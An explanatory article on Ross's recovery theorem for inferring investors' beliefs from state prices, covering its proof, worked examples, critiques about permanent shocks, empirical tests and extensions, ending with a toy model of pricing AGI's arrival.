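Ross considers an economy that is always in one of m states, such as normal times or recession, and can move to another at regular intervals. The chance of moving to a given state depends only on the current state, not on earlier states or the date. In each state, people can buy a claim on every state the economy might be in next, so there are m² state prices, one for each pair of current and next states.

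Every state price is a real-world probability multiplied by a pricing kernel. QuantEcon's lecture counts the unknowns in an economy with m states. There are m² probabilities of moving from one state to another, but those from any one starting state add up to one, so only m² − m are free. The kernel can have a different value for each of the m² moves. That makes 2m² − m unknowns, with only m² prices to determine them. An economy with two states has six unknowns and four prices. One with eleven states, the number Ross used for the American stock market, has 231 unknowns and 121 prices.

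Some of these prices are also hypothetical, because in normal times nobody can see what claims would cost if the economy were already in recession. *Generalized Recovery* (Jensen, Lando and Pedersen, 2015) compares knowing them to knowing the prices in "parallel universes".

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires that prices allow no arbitrage, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the pricing kernel is *transition independent*.

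Without arbitrage, no state price can be negative. If one were, a trader could collect money for accepting a claim that might pay her a dollar and could never cost her anything.

A move from one state to another may take several steps, as when the economy can enter a deep recession only after a mild one. If the economy could never reach some states from others, it might consist of separate parts, and prices would not show how marginal utility compares between them. The condition also excludes a state that the economy can never leave, although Ross's 2011 working paper included a version of the theorem for one such state.

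Transition independence means that the pricing kernel for a move from state i to state j has the form

kernel = δ × h_j / h_i

Here δ is a constant discount factor, written β in the earlier example of the AGI claim, and h is a positive number for each state. In a model with one representative investor, h is her marginal utility, and the formula is the same as the kernel for the AGI claim. The theorem also requires her marginal utility to depend only on the current state, so it must be the same in every recession, however many recessions and recoveries came before. Multiplying the kernel for going from normal times into recession by the kernel for coming back therefore always gives δ². Critics object mainly to this restriction on marginal utility, because it leaves out risks with permanent effects.

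Economists also disagree about which preferences satisfy it. Ross states in a footnote that it holds for preferences that separate attitudes to risk from the willingness to move consumption between years, like those Wachter and Wachter assume. Qin and Linetsky (2014), in *Positive Eigenfunctions of Markovian Pricing Operators*, cite work by Hansen, Scheinkman and Borovička showing that it generally does not hold for such preferences.

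Transition independence reduces the kernel's unknowns from m² to m, because only the ratios between the values of h matter, leaving m − 1 ratios and δ. Adding the m² − m free probabilities gives m² unknowns, as many as there are prices. As Jensen and colleagues observe, this count makes the theorem plausible but doesn't prove it. The equations multiply unknowns together, and such equations can have several solutions or none.

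### The proof

Let s_ij be the price in state i of a claim on state j, and let f_ij be the real-world probability of moving from i to j. Transition independence gives

s_ij = δ × (h_j / h_i) × f_ij

and therefore

f_ij = (1/δ) × (h_i / h_j) × s_ij

The probabilities of all possible moves from state i add up to one. If we write z_j for 1/h_j, add up the last equation over every j and rearrange it, we get

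s_i1 z_1 + s_i2 z_2 + … + s_im z_m = δ z_i

There is one such equation for each starting state, and none of them contains a probability. Ross arranges the state prices in a matrix P, with a row for each current state and a column for each state in the next period. (P stands for prices here, not probabilities.) The equations then become

Pz = δz

We can think of z_j as the dollars an asset pays in state j. The left side of the equation is the asset's price in each state, so the price is always the same fraction δ of what the asset pays in that state. Qin and Linetsky call this asset an eigen-security. It pays less in states where a dollar is worth more to the investor, by exactly enough to make its payoff equally valuable to her in every state. She would therefore pay the same for it whatever probabilities she assigned to the states, which is why we can find z before we know the probabilities.

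Here z is an *eigenvector* of P, and δ is its *eigenvalue*. A matrix with m rows can have up to m different eigenvalues, so there may be several candidates. The entries of z must all be positive, because marginal utility is positive. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result about matrices without negative entries, shows that if every state can be reached from every other, P has exactly one such eigenvector, apart from multiplying all its entries by the same number. Its eigenvalue is the largest. This solution gives δ and the ratios between the values of h, and the formula for f_ij then gives every probability.

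### Normal times and recession

Suppose an economy has two states, normal times and recession, and can change from one to the other once a year. Claims that pay a dollar next year have the following prices:

| Current state | Claim on normal times | Claim on recession | Riskless bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 93.1 cents | 5.88 cents | 98.98 cents |
| Recession | 24.5 cents | 68.6 cents | 93.1 cents |

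The matrix P is therefore [0.931, 0.0588; 0.245, 0.686]. Its eigenvalues are the solutions of

(0.931 − δ) × (0.686 − δ) = 0.0588 × 0.245

which are 0.98 and 0.637. Taking the larger one, the equation for normal times is

0.931 z₁ + 0.0588 z₂ = 0.98 z₁

so z₂ is 0.833 times z₁. An asset that pays $1 in normal times and 83.3 cents in recession costs 98 cents in normal times. In recession it costs 81.7 cents, which is also 98% of what it pays there.

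Since h is 1/z, an extra dollar is worth 1.2 times as much in recession as in normal times. The recovered probability of moving from normal times into recession is 0.0588 × 0.833 ÷ 0.98, or 5%. The risk-neutral probability is 0.0588 ÷ 0.9898, or about 5.9%. If the economy is already in recession, the recovered probability that it will still be in recession next year is 70%, compared with a risk-neutral probability of 74%.

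The eigenvalue of 0.637 also solves the equations, but its eigenvector is (1, −5). An extra dollar would then make people worse off in recession, and the chance of going from normal times into recession would be −46%.

Long-maturity bonds provide another way to find the positive eigenvector. In this economy, a one-year bond costs 94% as much in recession as in normal times, a two-year bond 90% and a ten-year bond 83.6%. The ratio approaches 83.3%, which is z₂ divided by z₁, as maturity increases. The drop in a bond's price for each extra year of maturity also approaches 2%, which corresponds to the δ of 0.98.

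### Why interest rates have to differ

Suppose instead that the riskless bond cost 98 cents in both states. The bond pays a dollar in each state, so its price would be the same fraction of its payoff in both. It would be the eigen-security, with z equal to (1, 1), and marginal utility would be the same in normal times and recession. The recovered probabilities would therefore equal the risk-neutral ones. Ross proves that this happens with any number of states if the riskless interest rate is the same in all of them.

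In the working paper, Ross calls this result "a bit odd". Economists can easily write down models in which investors dislike risk and the interest rate never changes, but the theorem treats those investors as indifferent to risk.

This is because marginal utility can't keep rising or falling in an economy that keeps returning to the same few states. In the state where it is highest, investors must expect it to fall on average, so they will pay less than δ for a riskless dollar next year. In the state where it is lowest, they must expect it to rise, so they will pay more than δ. In the example, marginal utility in normal times is 1 and investors expect an average of 1.01 next year, so the bond costs 0.98 × 1.01, or 98.98 cents. In recession, marginal utility is 1.2 and investors expect an average of 1.14, so the bond costs 0.98 × 1.14 ÷ 1.2, or 93.1 cents. If the bond cost the same in both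 states, marginal utility couldn't differ between them.

Under Ross's assumptions, all the evidence about risk aversion comes from differences in interest rates between states. A researcher who mismeasures those differences will also recover the wrong beliefs.

### Economies that keep growing

If consumption can grow without limit, marginal utility has no highest or lowest value. It can keep falling for ever, so the interest rate can be constant even if investors are risk-averse. Ross shows that state prices then no longer determine beliefs. His example is an economy with constant relative risk aversion in which consumption grows at a random rate and the prospects for growth are the same every year. Even if we know how volatile growth is, state prices provide only two numbers to determine three unknowns: expected growth, γ and the rate at which investors discount the future.

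Under Ross's formulas, different investors can produce exactly the same state prices. In each row of the next table, growth has a volatility of 20% and the riskless rate is 2% a year.

| γ | Expected growth per year | Discount rate per year | Chance that consumption falls within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4% | 2% | 62% |
| 2 | 4% | 6% | 46% |
| 3 | 8% | 2% | 38% |

These are three of infinitely many possibilities. Jensen and colleagues show that recovery is generally possible, even if probabilities change over time, when there are prices for at least as many future dates as there are states. But in a standard model of growth, each extra date adds at least two states, one above the previous highest and one below the previous lowest, so there are always more states than dates.

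Ross's practical solution is to truncate the range of outcomes by treating everything above some high level as one state and everything below some low level as another. This assumes that marginal utility is constant within each extreme state. In the words of the working paper, Ross assumes that the market is indifferent between "the really calamitous" and "the even more calamitous".

Truncation gives a unique answer, but a calculation in QuantEcon's lecture shows that this answer can come from the artificial limits. The lecture restricts the economy in the last row of the table to eleven states, calculates the state prices and then recovers the original beliefs almost perfectly. A one-year bond costs about 98 cents in each of the five middle states, but 72 cents in the lowest state and $1.34 in the highest, because the truncated economy can't fall below the lowest state or rise above the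 highest. Since interest rates hardly differ in the middle, nearly all the evidence about risk aversion comes from the two ends. Ross suggests checking whether the results change when the outcomes are truncated at different points.

Other researchers have extended the theorem without requiring a finite list of states. Qin and Linetsky prove a version for economies that keep returning to the same conditions. This excludes, for example, an economy where interest rates rise for ever.

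### Crash probabilities from option prices

To show how the theorem might work in practice, Ross applied it to S&P 500 option prices from 27 April 2011. He took the prices from a bank's price sheet, which he obtained under a non-disclosure agreement. He divided the index into eleven levels, from 36% below its value that day to 57% above, and calculated the state price of each level for twelve dates, three months apart.

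All these prices applied to the market as it was that day, so the claims that paid after three months gave him only one row of P. He found the others by comparing maturities, a step that the economy with normal times and recession can illustrate. Suppose the economy is now in normal times, and we want the price of a claim that pays a dollar if there is a recession in two years. Next year the claim will be worth 5.88 cents if times are still normal, and 68.6 cents if there is a recession. Its price today must be

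0.931 × 0.0588 + 0.0588 × 0.686 = 0.095

or 9.5 cents. Someone who can see this price and the one-year prices can work backwards to the 68.6 cents, even though there is no recession at the time.

This method works only if the matrix P is the same every year, which Jensen and colleagues think is unlikely in real markets. The method also magnifies small errors. If the two-year price were half a cent too high, the calculation would give 77.1 cents instead of 68.6. The recovered chance of going from normal times into recession would rise from 5% to 6.5%, which is above the risk-neutral figure. We would wrongly conclude that people value an extra dollar less in a recession than in normal times.

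Ross had eleven states and imperfect prices, so he looked for the matrix that came closest to fitting all twelve dates. He also required the prices in each row to rise to a single peak and then fall. He then applied the theorem to this matrix to get the probabilities investors assigned to large falls in the index over six months. The table compares them with the historical record and with risk-neutral probabilities calculated from his state prices.

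| Fall in the S&P 500 over six months | Historical | Recovered | Risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 32% | 0.08% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| More than 26% | 0.2% | 2.2% | 4.2% |

(Ross labels the same two groups of outcomes slightly differently in his list of state prices, as falls of 36% and 30%.)

According to these estimates, investors thought that a fall of more than 32% was about 15 times as likely as history suggested. They also valued an extra dollar 1.86 times as much in the lowest state as at the current level of the index. Beliefs and risk aversion would therefore each explain a substantial part of the price of crash insurance.

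Ross's historical figures may underestimate the chance of a long crash. He created 5,000 six-month periods by combining monthly returns from 1960 to 2010 at random, which breaks up runs of bad months. Only four of these periods had a fall of more than 32%. A large gap between the recovered and historical figures could also arise because investors were too pessimistic or because the recovery went wrong.

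The estimates showed signs of trouble. The state prices implied an interest rate of 1.85% a year over one year but 7.93% over three years, well above actual market rates. As a result, the recovered premium for holding shares became negative at two and a half years. Ross blamed his rough calculation of the state prices, not the theorem itself. But the theorem depends on differences in interest rates, and those in his matrix were implausible. A three-month riskless bond would cost 89 cents if the index were 43% above its current level, and $1.09 if it were 57% above.

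The recovered δ was 1.0018 a quarter, which would mean people slightly prefer consumption later to consumption now. With monthly data it was 0.9977. Ross took the difference as a warning of how sensitive the procedure is and described his results as "indicative rather than conclusive".

Ross also defined each state by the level of the index alone, although he acknowledged that expected volatility matters too. A market that has just fallen 20% in a panic to a given level would therefore be in the same state as one that has spent a calm year at that level.

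## Why do critics say the theorem recovers the wrong probabilities?

Some of the odd results in Ross's estimates came from rough data, and better data could fix them. Borovička and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They argue that even with perfect prices, the theorem recovers investors' beliefs only if the risks investors face have no permanent effects on marginal utility. If some do, the method still produces a complete set of probabilities, and no one can tell from the state prices that they are wrong.

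### Different beliefs that fit the same prices

In the economy with normal times and recession, Ross's method recovered a 5% chance of moving from normal times into recession and a 70% chance of staying in recession. Suppose investors actually put these chances at 3% and 60%. The state prices can still be the same if the pricing kernel is different.

| Move | State price | Recovered probability | Kernel | Investors' probability | Kernel |
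|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal to normal | 93.1 cents | 95% | 0.98 | 97% | 0.96 |
| Normal to recession | 5.88 cents | 5% | 1.18 | 3% | 1.96 |
| Recession to normal | 24.5 cents | 30% | 0.82 | 40% | 0.61 |
| Recession to recession | 68.6 cents | 70% | 0.98 | 60% | 1.14 |

These investors think recessions are rarer and shorter than the recovered probabilities imply, but they value a dollar in a recession more highly. In Ross's version, the two-year kernel must be the same whether the economy goes into recession and recovers or stays normal throughout, and it is 0.96 in both cases. For these investors, it is 1.20 with a recession and recovery and 0.92 for two normal years. An extra dollar is therefore worth about 30% more to them after a recession and recovery than after two normal years. That makes sense if recessions leave people permanently poorer. With a γ of 4, a lasting 6% loss of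 consumption would be enough to explain the difference.

We can turn one set of probabilities into the other with a running score. Start with a score of 1. Each year, multiply it by the recovered probability of whatever move the economy makes, divided by the investors' probability of that move. If normal times continue, the score changes by a factor of 95/97, and if a recession begins, by 5/3. In normal times, investors expect an average factor of

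0.97 × 95/97 + 0.03 × 5/3 = 1

The average is also 1 in a recession. The score's expected future value therefore always equals its current value, which makes it a martingale. The score is also always positive.

Borovička and colleagues show that any positive martingale built from the economy's moves in this way defines another set of probabilities, and that these probabilities give all the same prices if the kernel is divided by the same martingale.

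If f_ij is the probability that investors assign to a move from state i to state j, and r_ij is the probability that Ross's method recovers, then

state price = δ × (h_j / h_i) × r_ij = [δ × (h_j / h_i) × (r_ij / f_ij)] × f_ij

The term in square brackets is the investors' true pricing kernel. Its last factor, r_ij / f_ij, gives the yearly change in the *martingale component*. Ross's assumption of transition independence means that this factor is 1 for every move, so the martingale component is constant. A full set of state prices determines r_ij, δ and the ratios between the values of h, but contains no information about r_ij / f_ij. Testing the assumption therefore requires evidence other than state prices.

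### Permanent shocks to consumption

The martingale component is easiest to see in an economy where losses are never made up. Suppose that consumption rises by 4% in nine years out of ten and falls by 10% in the tenth. Each year is independent of the others, and investors have constant relative risk aversion with a γ of 4. If g is the growth factor, either 1.04 or 0.9, the kernel for one year is

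β × g^−4

The average of g^−4 is 0.9 × 0.855 + 0.1 × 1.524, or 0.922. We can therefore split the kernel into two parts:

0.922β × [g^−4 / 0.922]

The first part is the constant price of a one-year riskless bond. The second part averages exactly 1, and later events never reverse it, because falls in consumption are permanent. Multiplying together the second part's values from successive years gives the martingale component.

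Ross's method leaves this component out of the kernel and includes it in the probabilities instead. The recovered chance of a fall is 0.1 × 1.524 ÷ 0.922, or 16.5%, when the true chance is 10%. The error grows with the horizon. The true chance of getting through ten years without a fall is 35%, but the recovered chance is 16%.

The theorem would work if consumption always returned to a steady trend. Consumption relative to the trend would then depend only on the current state, and the kernel would be a constant times (c_j / c_i)^−γ. A recession would raise marginal utility and the recovery would lower it by the same factor, which is the pattern Ross assumes. Borovička and colleagues treat this case as an exception among models of consumption, because the only uncertainty it allows about long-run consumption comes from fluctuations around the trend.

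### Why long-term risk appears to earn nothing

Borovička and colleagues call the recovered probabilities "long-term risk neutral" because they remove the reward for risk from payoffs in the distant future, whereas ordinary risk-neutral probabilities remove it over one period.

In the economy with normal times and recession, an extra dollar under Ross's kernel is never worth more than 1.2 times its value in normal times, apart from discounting, whether it arrives in one year or in fifty. The total adjustment for risk over fifty years is therefore also at most a factor of 1.2, which is close to nothing per year. Permanent shocks accumulate, so investors who dislike them will demand a premium for every year, however distant the payoff. The theorem can match the low price of such a payoff only if it assigns higher probabilities to bad outcomes.

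The economy with permanent falls shows the result in numbers. Average growth is 2.6% a year, and a claim on consumption at any future date earns an average of about 0.9 percentage points a year more than a riskless bond. Under the recovered probabilities, average growth is only 1.7% and the premium is zero. An analyst who trusted them would conclude that investors were pessimistic about growth and didn't mind risk. (The premium disappears even at short horizons here because the interest rate is constant. Usually some of it survives.)

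Lars Hansen and José Scheinkman, two of the critics, had used the same eigenvector in 2009 to study how markets price long-term risk. They distinguished the resulting probabilities from the true ones. Ross's contribution was to interpret the resulting probabilities as beliefs.

### Recursive preferences and Ross's footnote

A martingale component can come from *recursive* preferences as well as from permanent shocks. These preferences separate an investor's attitude to risk from her willingness to move consumption between years. Economists call them recursive because her wellbeing today depends on how good her future looks as well as on what she consumes now. Ross says in a footnote that they satisfy transition independence.

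Borovička and colleagues test a simple case in which consumption always returns to its trend, so there are no permanent shocks. They fix the willingness to move consumption between years at the level that logarithmic utility implies and let γ vary. If trend growth is zero, the kernel is

kernel = β × (c_i / c_j) × (w_j / average w)

Here w_j equals e^((1−γ)v_j), where v_j measures the investor's lifetime prospects in state j, and the average is over all the states that could follow state i. The last factor therefore has an average of 1, like the martingale component in the earlier example. To satisfy Ross's condition, its denominator would have to equal w_i, the value of w in the current state. The two are equal in every state only if w is the same everywhere, as it is when γ is 1 or when prospects are equally good in all states.

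Ross's footnote is therefore wrong as a general claim. In this example, it holds when γ is 1, but the preferences are then just ordinary logarithmic utility. When γ is above 1, w is larger in states with poor prospects, so Ross's method overestimates the probability of those states.

But the error may be small. The state prices in the first table would also arise if consumption were a sixth lower in recession than in normal times, investors discounted the future by 2% a year, and γ were 10. Investors would then put the chance of moving into recession at 4.6% and the chance of staying there at 68%, close to the recovered 5% and 70%. Recessions in this economy last about three years on average and do no permanent damage, so being in one reduces lifetime prospects by only about 1%. Recursive preferences cause much larger errors when bad news about the future is long-lasting.

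### How large the error could be

Borovička and colleagues show a more serious case using Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron's long-run risk model. In this model, consumption has permanent shocks, its expected growth rate drifts slowly up and down, and its volatility also changes. A typical change in expected growth takes almost three years to fade by half. Investors have recursive preferences with a γ of 10.

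Their charts show that the recovered probabilities give too much weight to low growth and high volatility, and to the two occurring together. Solving the model with their published parameters gives the following long-run averages:

| Probabilities | Growth of consumption per year | Variance of shocks, relative to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Recovered | −2.3% | 1.13 |
| Risk-neutral | −1.8% | 1.10 |

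If the recovered probabilities were investors' beliefs, investors would expect consumption to shrink by 2.3% a year forever. In this model, the recovery theorem does slightly worse than making no correction for risk. Ross's method estimates marginal utility from the prices of long-term bonds, which are worth more in this model when growth is slow. This makes an extra dollar appear to be worth less in periods of slow growth, when it is really worth more, so the method must assign those periods even higher probabilities to match the prices.

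Borovička and colleagues use the model to show that the errors could be substantial, and they acknowledge that only data can settle whether they are. A γ of 10 is higher than many economists would accept, and lower values would reduce the gap. But economists designed the long-run risk model to explain actual share prices and interest rates, so Ross's defenders can't easily dismiss it as contrived.

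### Evidence from long-term bonds

Researchers can look for a martingale component without a full set of state prices, by comparing the returns on other assets with those on bonds of very long maturity. In Ross's model, the return on such a bond between state i and state j is h_i / (δ × h_j), which is exactly 1 divided by his kernel. In general, therefore,

kernel = change in the martingale component ÷ return on a very long-term bond

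For any asset, the kernel multiplied by the asset's return must average 1. If the martingale component were constant, the asset's return divided by the long-term bond's return would therefore average 1. The average logarithm of a quantity that averages 1 can't be above zero, so no asset could have a higher average logarithmic return than the long-term bond. This means investors couldn't expect any investment to grow faster over the long run than very long-term bonds.

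American shares have grown much faster than long-term government bonds over most long periods. In 2005 Fernando Alvarez and Urban Jermann used this kind of comparison to set a lower limit on the size of the martingale component. Borovička and colleagues say their study and a later one by Gurdip Bakshi and Fousseni Chabi-Yo support a "substantial" component.

According to Horvath's *Arbitrage-Based Recovery* (2024), Bakshi, Chabi-Yo and Xiaohui Gao used options on 30-year Treasury bond futures and found that the martingale component was unlikely to be constant. Qin, Linetsky and Yutian Nie reached the same conclusion using US government bond data.

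A defender of Ross could question how these studies measure expectations. No bond has an infinite maturity, so researchers approximate the return on one. More importantly, average past returns show what happened, not what investors expected. If investors had always been too pessimistic about shares, the kernel might have no martingale component under their own beliefs, and Ross's method would recover those beliefs correctly. Borovička and colleagues accept this interpretation, in which the component measures the gap between investors' beliefs and reality. The bond evidence therefore counts against Ross's assumption only if investors' expectations were roughly right on average. But if they weren't, the recovered probabilities would be poor forecasts.

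### Do recovered probabilities predict share prices?

Jackwerth and Menner (2020), in *Does the Ross recovery theorem work empirically?*, tested the theorem's forecasts using more than 30 years of S&P 500 options. For each month, they recovered the probability of every level the index might reach a month later. If those probabilities were correct, the index should have finished in the lowest tenth of the recovered distribution about a tenth of the time, and likewise for every other tenth. Several versions of this test rejected the recovered probabilities, which also failed to predict average returns or the variance of returns.

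Part of the problem arises before researchers apply the theorem, when they infer the state prices for other levels of the index. Horvath reports that Jackwerth and Menner often found the highest state prices for large jumps in the index, although one would expect them for small changes. The prices also implied riskless interest rates that were often negative, and some were several hundred percent.

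Adding sensible economic restrictions made the forecasts even worse. An earlier draft, Jackwerth and Menner's *Does the Ross Recovery Theorem work Empirically?* (2017), attributed this to unstable calculations and the limited range of pricing kernels that the restricted versions could produce. Mu's *The Ross Recovery Theorem and The Term Structure of Interest Rates* (2022) suggests a possible reason for the limited range. Recovered and risk-neutral probabilities are identical when interest rates don't differ, and they were still close in an example with market interest rates. Researchers may therefore find almost no risk aversion if they keep interest rates realistic, but may get absurd prices if they let rates vary freely.

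These tests are harder for a defender to explain away than the bond evidence, but they examine the theorem and the data processing together, so a failure could come from either. They also can't rule out that the method correctly recovered beliefs that were bad forecasts.

### Replies that remove the finite list of states

Several researchers have tried to rescue recovery by relaxing Ross's other assumptions, such as his finite list of possible states. According to Qin and Linetsky, Peter Carr and Jiming Yu proved a version in 2012 for *diffusions*, random processes that move continuously without jumps, as long as they stay between fixed limits. Johan Walden then showed that recovery can work without any limits if the process isn't drawn towards either extreme. Qin and Linetsky's own version covers a much wider class of processes, including ones that jump, provided that the economy keeps returning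 to the same conditions.

At its strongest, this reply shows that Ross used a finite list for convenience. The theorem doesn't require assuming that the worst imaginable crash is only slightly worse than the last one in the data.

With a continuous range of states, Ross's equations may have many positive solutions. The extensions select one by requiring the economy to keep returning to the same conditions, but that solution need not be the right one. Borovička and colleagues give an example, with changing volatility and a constant interest rate, where two positive solutions have a simple form and neither gives the true probabilities. The extensions by Carr and Yu, Walden, and Qin and Linetsky all keep transition independence, so they don't answer the objection about the martingale component.

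Borovička and colleagues argue that the theorem would be nearly useless in practice even if no shock were truly permanent, as a defender might argue. If consumption always returned to its trend eventually, even after a century, the theorem would be correct in principle. But as shocks become more persistent, many other solutions come closer to satisfying the equations, and tiny errors in prices are then enough to make the wrong solution look like the right one.

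### Generalized Recovery

Jensen and colleagues drop the assumption that the probabilities of moving between states are the same every year. They use only today's prices for claims that pay at several future dates, so they don't have to reconstruct prices for states the economy isn't in.

Suppose there are S possible states and T future dates. Each date provides S state prices, which give S equations, but adds only S − 1 unknown probabilities, since the probabilities for a date must add up to one. That leaves one spare equation per date. These T equations have to determine S other unknowns, namely δ and the S − 1 ratios between marginal utilities. Recovery therefore needs at least as many dates as states.

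The economy with normal times and recession has two states, so two dates are enough. If times are normal now, claims on normal times and recession cost 93.1 and 5.88 cents for next year, and 88.1 and 9.5 cents for the year after. If z is the inverse of marginal utility in recession, relative to normal times, the two spare equations are

0.931 + 0.0588z = δ

0.881 + 0.095z = δ²

With unrounded prices, the only solution with a positive z is the one Ross's method found, δ = 0.98 and z = 0.833. The new method would still work if the chance of recession were different in the second year.

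This fully answers one objection to Ross, because it doesn't assume that the economy follows the same probabilities every year. It only partly answers the objection about permanent shocks, because an economy that can keep growing or shrinking usually has more states than dates. Jensen and colleagues handle this case by assuming a formula for marginal utility with only a few unknown numbers. If the formula has N unknowns, prices for more than N + 1 dates are generally enough to recover the probabilities, however many states there are.

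They try this on a model economy in which consumption either rises by 5.4% or falls by 1.8% each period, with permanent effects. Each change is slightly more likely to be in the opposite direction from the last. Using prices for 20 dates, they recover the true γ of 4, the δ of 0.98 and all the probabilities. But they have to assume constant relative risk aversion and know how much people consume in each state. When they make rises and falls equally likely in every period, interest rates become constant and the method fails, because infinitely many combinations of γ and δ fit the prices.

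Borovička and colleagues allow for a similar solution, showing that recovery is possible for someone who can specify the martingale component in advance, for example by knowing γ and how consumption behaves. The disagreement is then about how much a researcher has to assume. Ross hoped to learn risk aversion from prices without assuming its form, but Generalized Recovery has to assume a form whenever the economy can grow without limit. It also assumes, as Ross did, that marginal utility depends only on the current state, so it doesn't help with recursive preferences.

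Jensen and colleagues tested their method on S&P 500 options from 1996 to 2015. At the end of each month they recovered the expected return and volatility for the following month. They estimated state prices with a model by David Bates and with a more flexible method by Jackwerth, and combined each set of estimates with two formulas for marginal utility. They then measured how much actual returns and volatility rose when the forecasts rose. A coefficient of 1 would mean they rose one for one.

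| State prices and formula | Returns, all months | Returns, without the financial crisis | Volatility, all months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bates, polynomial | 0.63 | 1.46 | 0.88 |
| Bates, piecewise linear | −7.05 | −2.80 | 0.87 |
| Jackwerth, polynomial | −1.01 | 1.06 | 0.76 |
| Jackwerth, piecewise linear | −0.57 | −0.17 | 0.77 |

None of the coefficients for returns differs significantly from zero. The average correlation between the four methods' forecasts of returns is only 0.35, though all four are supposed to measure the same expectation.

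The volatility forecasts did much better, explaining more than half the variation in actual volatility. The VIX, an index of volatility calculated from option prices without any recovery, explained slightly more, but the recovered forecasts were less biased. Since options already contain good information about volatility, this success is only weak evidence that the method can separate beliefs from risk aversion. Expected returns test this more directly because they depend on that separation. A further test also rejected the recovered probabilities as a complete description of the market. Jensen and colleagues point out that the problem may be that they used the index level as the only state, a simplification Ross also made.

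### A version that passes the tests

The most successful recent version is Horvath's, which needs option prices for only one maturity. Like most researchers who apply the theorem, he defines each state by the level of a share index. He points out that the index is also an asset with a known price.

Suppose that the index stands at 100, pays no dividends, and will be at either 120 or 80 next year. If the claims on these two states cost 54 and 44 cents, the index is worth 0.54 × 120 + 0.44 × 80 = 100, as it should be. Its price today is therefore the whole of its payoff, in the sense that Ross's equations hold with the index levels as z and a δ of exactly 1. Only one positive solution can exist, so this must be the one that his method would find. The kernel is 1 divided by the return on the index, and each recovered probability is the state price multiplied by that return:

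0.54 × 1.2 = 64.8%

0.44 × 0.8 = 35.2%

The risk-neutral probabilities are about 55% and 45%. When the index pays dividends, Horvath measures prices in units of an account that grows with the dividends, and the same reasoning applies.

He also proves that if dividends are never negative, the δ recovered by Ross's original method can't be above 1 without allowing arbitrage. Ross's quarterly estimate of 1.0018 exceeds this limit, which is further evidence that his matrix of state prices was faulty.

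Horvath tested his probabilities on more than 26 years of S&P 500 options and couldn't reject the hypothesis that monthly returns followed those probabilities. This is a much better result than Jackwerth and Menner found for earlier methods. Horvath's method also avoids the unstable step of combining many maturities.

But the success doesn't prove Ross's original claim. Horvath shows that Ross's probabilities are the beliefs of an investor with logarithmic utility, or a γ of 1, who puts all her money in the index. The method gives a γ of 1 whatever the option prices are, so it can't measure how risk-averse investors really are. In the example, an investor with a γ of 3 and all her money in the index would pay the same prices if she put the chance of a rise at 81%.

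Horvath also finds that the martingale component is large and volatile in the data. He says the kernel in his method is probably not the part of the true kernel that Ross's theorem is supposed to isolate. Horvath's kernel implies an expected return equal to a lower limit that Ian Martin derived in 2017 without the recovery theorem. Martin found this limit close to the actual expected return on the American market. Horvath's probabilities may therefore fit because a γ of 1 happens to be a good approximation for monthly share returns.

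Other recent work moves away from a single set of beliefs. Horvath notes that a study by Altan Pazarbaşı, Paul Schneider and Grigory Vilkov, which appeared in its final form in 2024, changes the framework to allow investors to disagree.

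## Could recovery work for an event that happens only once?

Ross's theorem suits recessions, which come and go. AGI would probably arrive once and stay, which would make it an *absorbing state*, one that the economy can enter but never leave. With such a state, the matrix of state prices is not *irreducible*, because the economy can't reach every state from every other. The Perron–Frobenius theorem then doesn't guarantee that Ross's equations have a positive solution, though they may still have one.

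### A two-state model of AGI

Suppose the world is in state 1 before AGI and in state 2 afterwards. The model is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. Claims that pay a dollar next year have the prices

P = [a, b; 0, d]

Before AGI, a is the price of a claim that pays if AGI still hasn't arrived next year, and b is the price of one that pays if it has. After AGI, a claim on a world without it is worthless, and d is the price of a riskless bond. Ross's equations become

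a z₁ + b z₂ = δ z₁

d z₂ = δ z₂

If z₂ is positive, the second equation means that δ equals d. The first then gives z₂ = z₁ × (d − a)/b, which is positive only if d is greater than a. The recovered chance that AGI arrives in any one year is

b z₂ / (d z₁) = 1 − a/d

The recovered probability does not depend on b, the price of the claim on AGI's arrival, even though that claim looks like the best evidence about AGI. The price affects only the recovered marginal-utility ratio k, which is b/(d − a).

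Nothing is uncertain after AGI in this model, so d measures how much less people value a dollar when they have to wait a year for it. The claim that costs a involves the same wait but might not pay. Dividing a by d removes the effect of waiting and leaves the chance that AGI doesn't arrive.

Now suppose that investors have constant relative risk aversion with a γ of 2, a discount factor β of 0.98 and a true belief that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each year. Consumption grows by 2% a year before AGI and by 2% a year after it, but it may jump in the year AGI arrives. Then a is 75.4 cents and d is 94.2 cents, and the method gives these results:

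| Consumption in the year AGI arrives | b | Risk-neutral chance | Recovered chance | Recovered k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 4.9 cents | 6% | 20% | 0.26 |
| Grows by 2% as usual | 18.8 cents | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Falls by 10% | 24.2 cents | 24% | 20% | 1.28 |

The recovered values of k are also correct. If growth is the same before and after AGI, Ross's method succeeds completely, even though AGI is permanent and may change consumption a lot.

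### If AGI changes the growth rate

Many people who think AGI will transform the economy expect it to speed up growth for years. If consumption grows by 10% a year after AGI instead of 2%, d falls to 81 cents, because people who will soon be much richer pay less now for a dollar next year. The price a doesn't change, so the recovered chance of AGI is 1 − 75.4/81, or about 7%, although investors believe it is 20%.

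If investors believe the chance is 2%, a is 92.3 cents, which is more than d. The equations then have no solution in which marginal utility is positive and finite in both states. A program that picked the largest eigenvalue would choose a, set z₂ to zero and report that AGI was impossible.

In general, the recovered chance is 1 − (1 − p) × (G₂/G₁)^γ, where p is the true chance and G₁ and G₂ are the yearly growth factors before and after AGI. With 2% growth before AGI and a γ of 2, this gives:

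| Growth after AGI | Recovered, if the true chance is 2% | Recovered, if the true chance is 20% | Lowest true chance with a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.8% | 23% | Any |
| 2% | 2% | 20% | Any |
| 5% | No solution | 15% | 5.6% |
| 10% | No solution | 7% | 14% |
| 15% | No solution | No solution | 21% |

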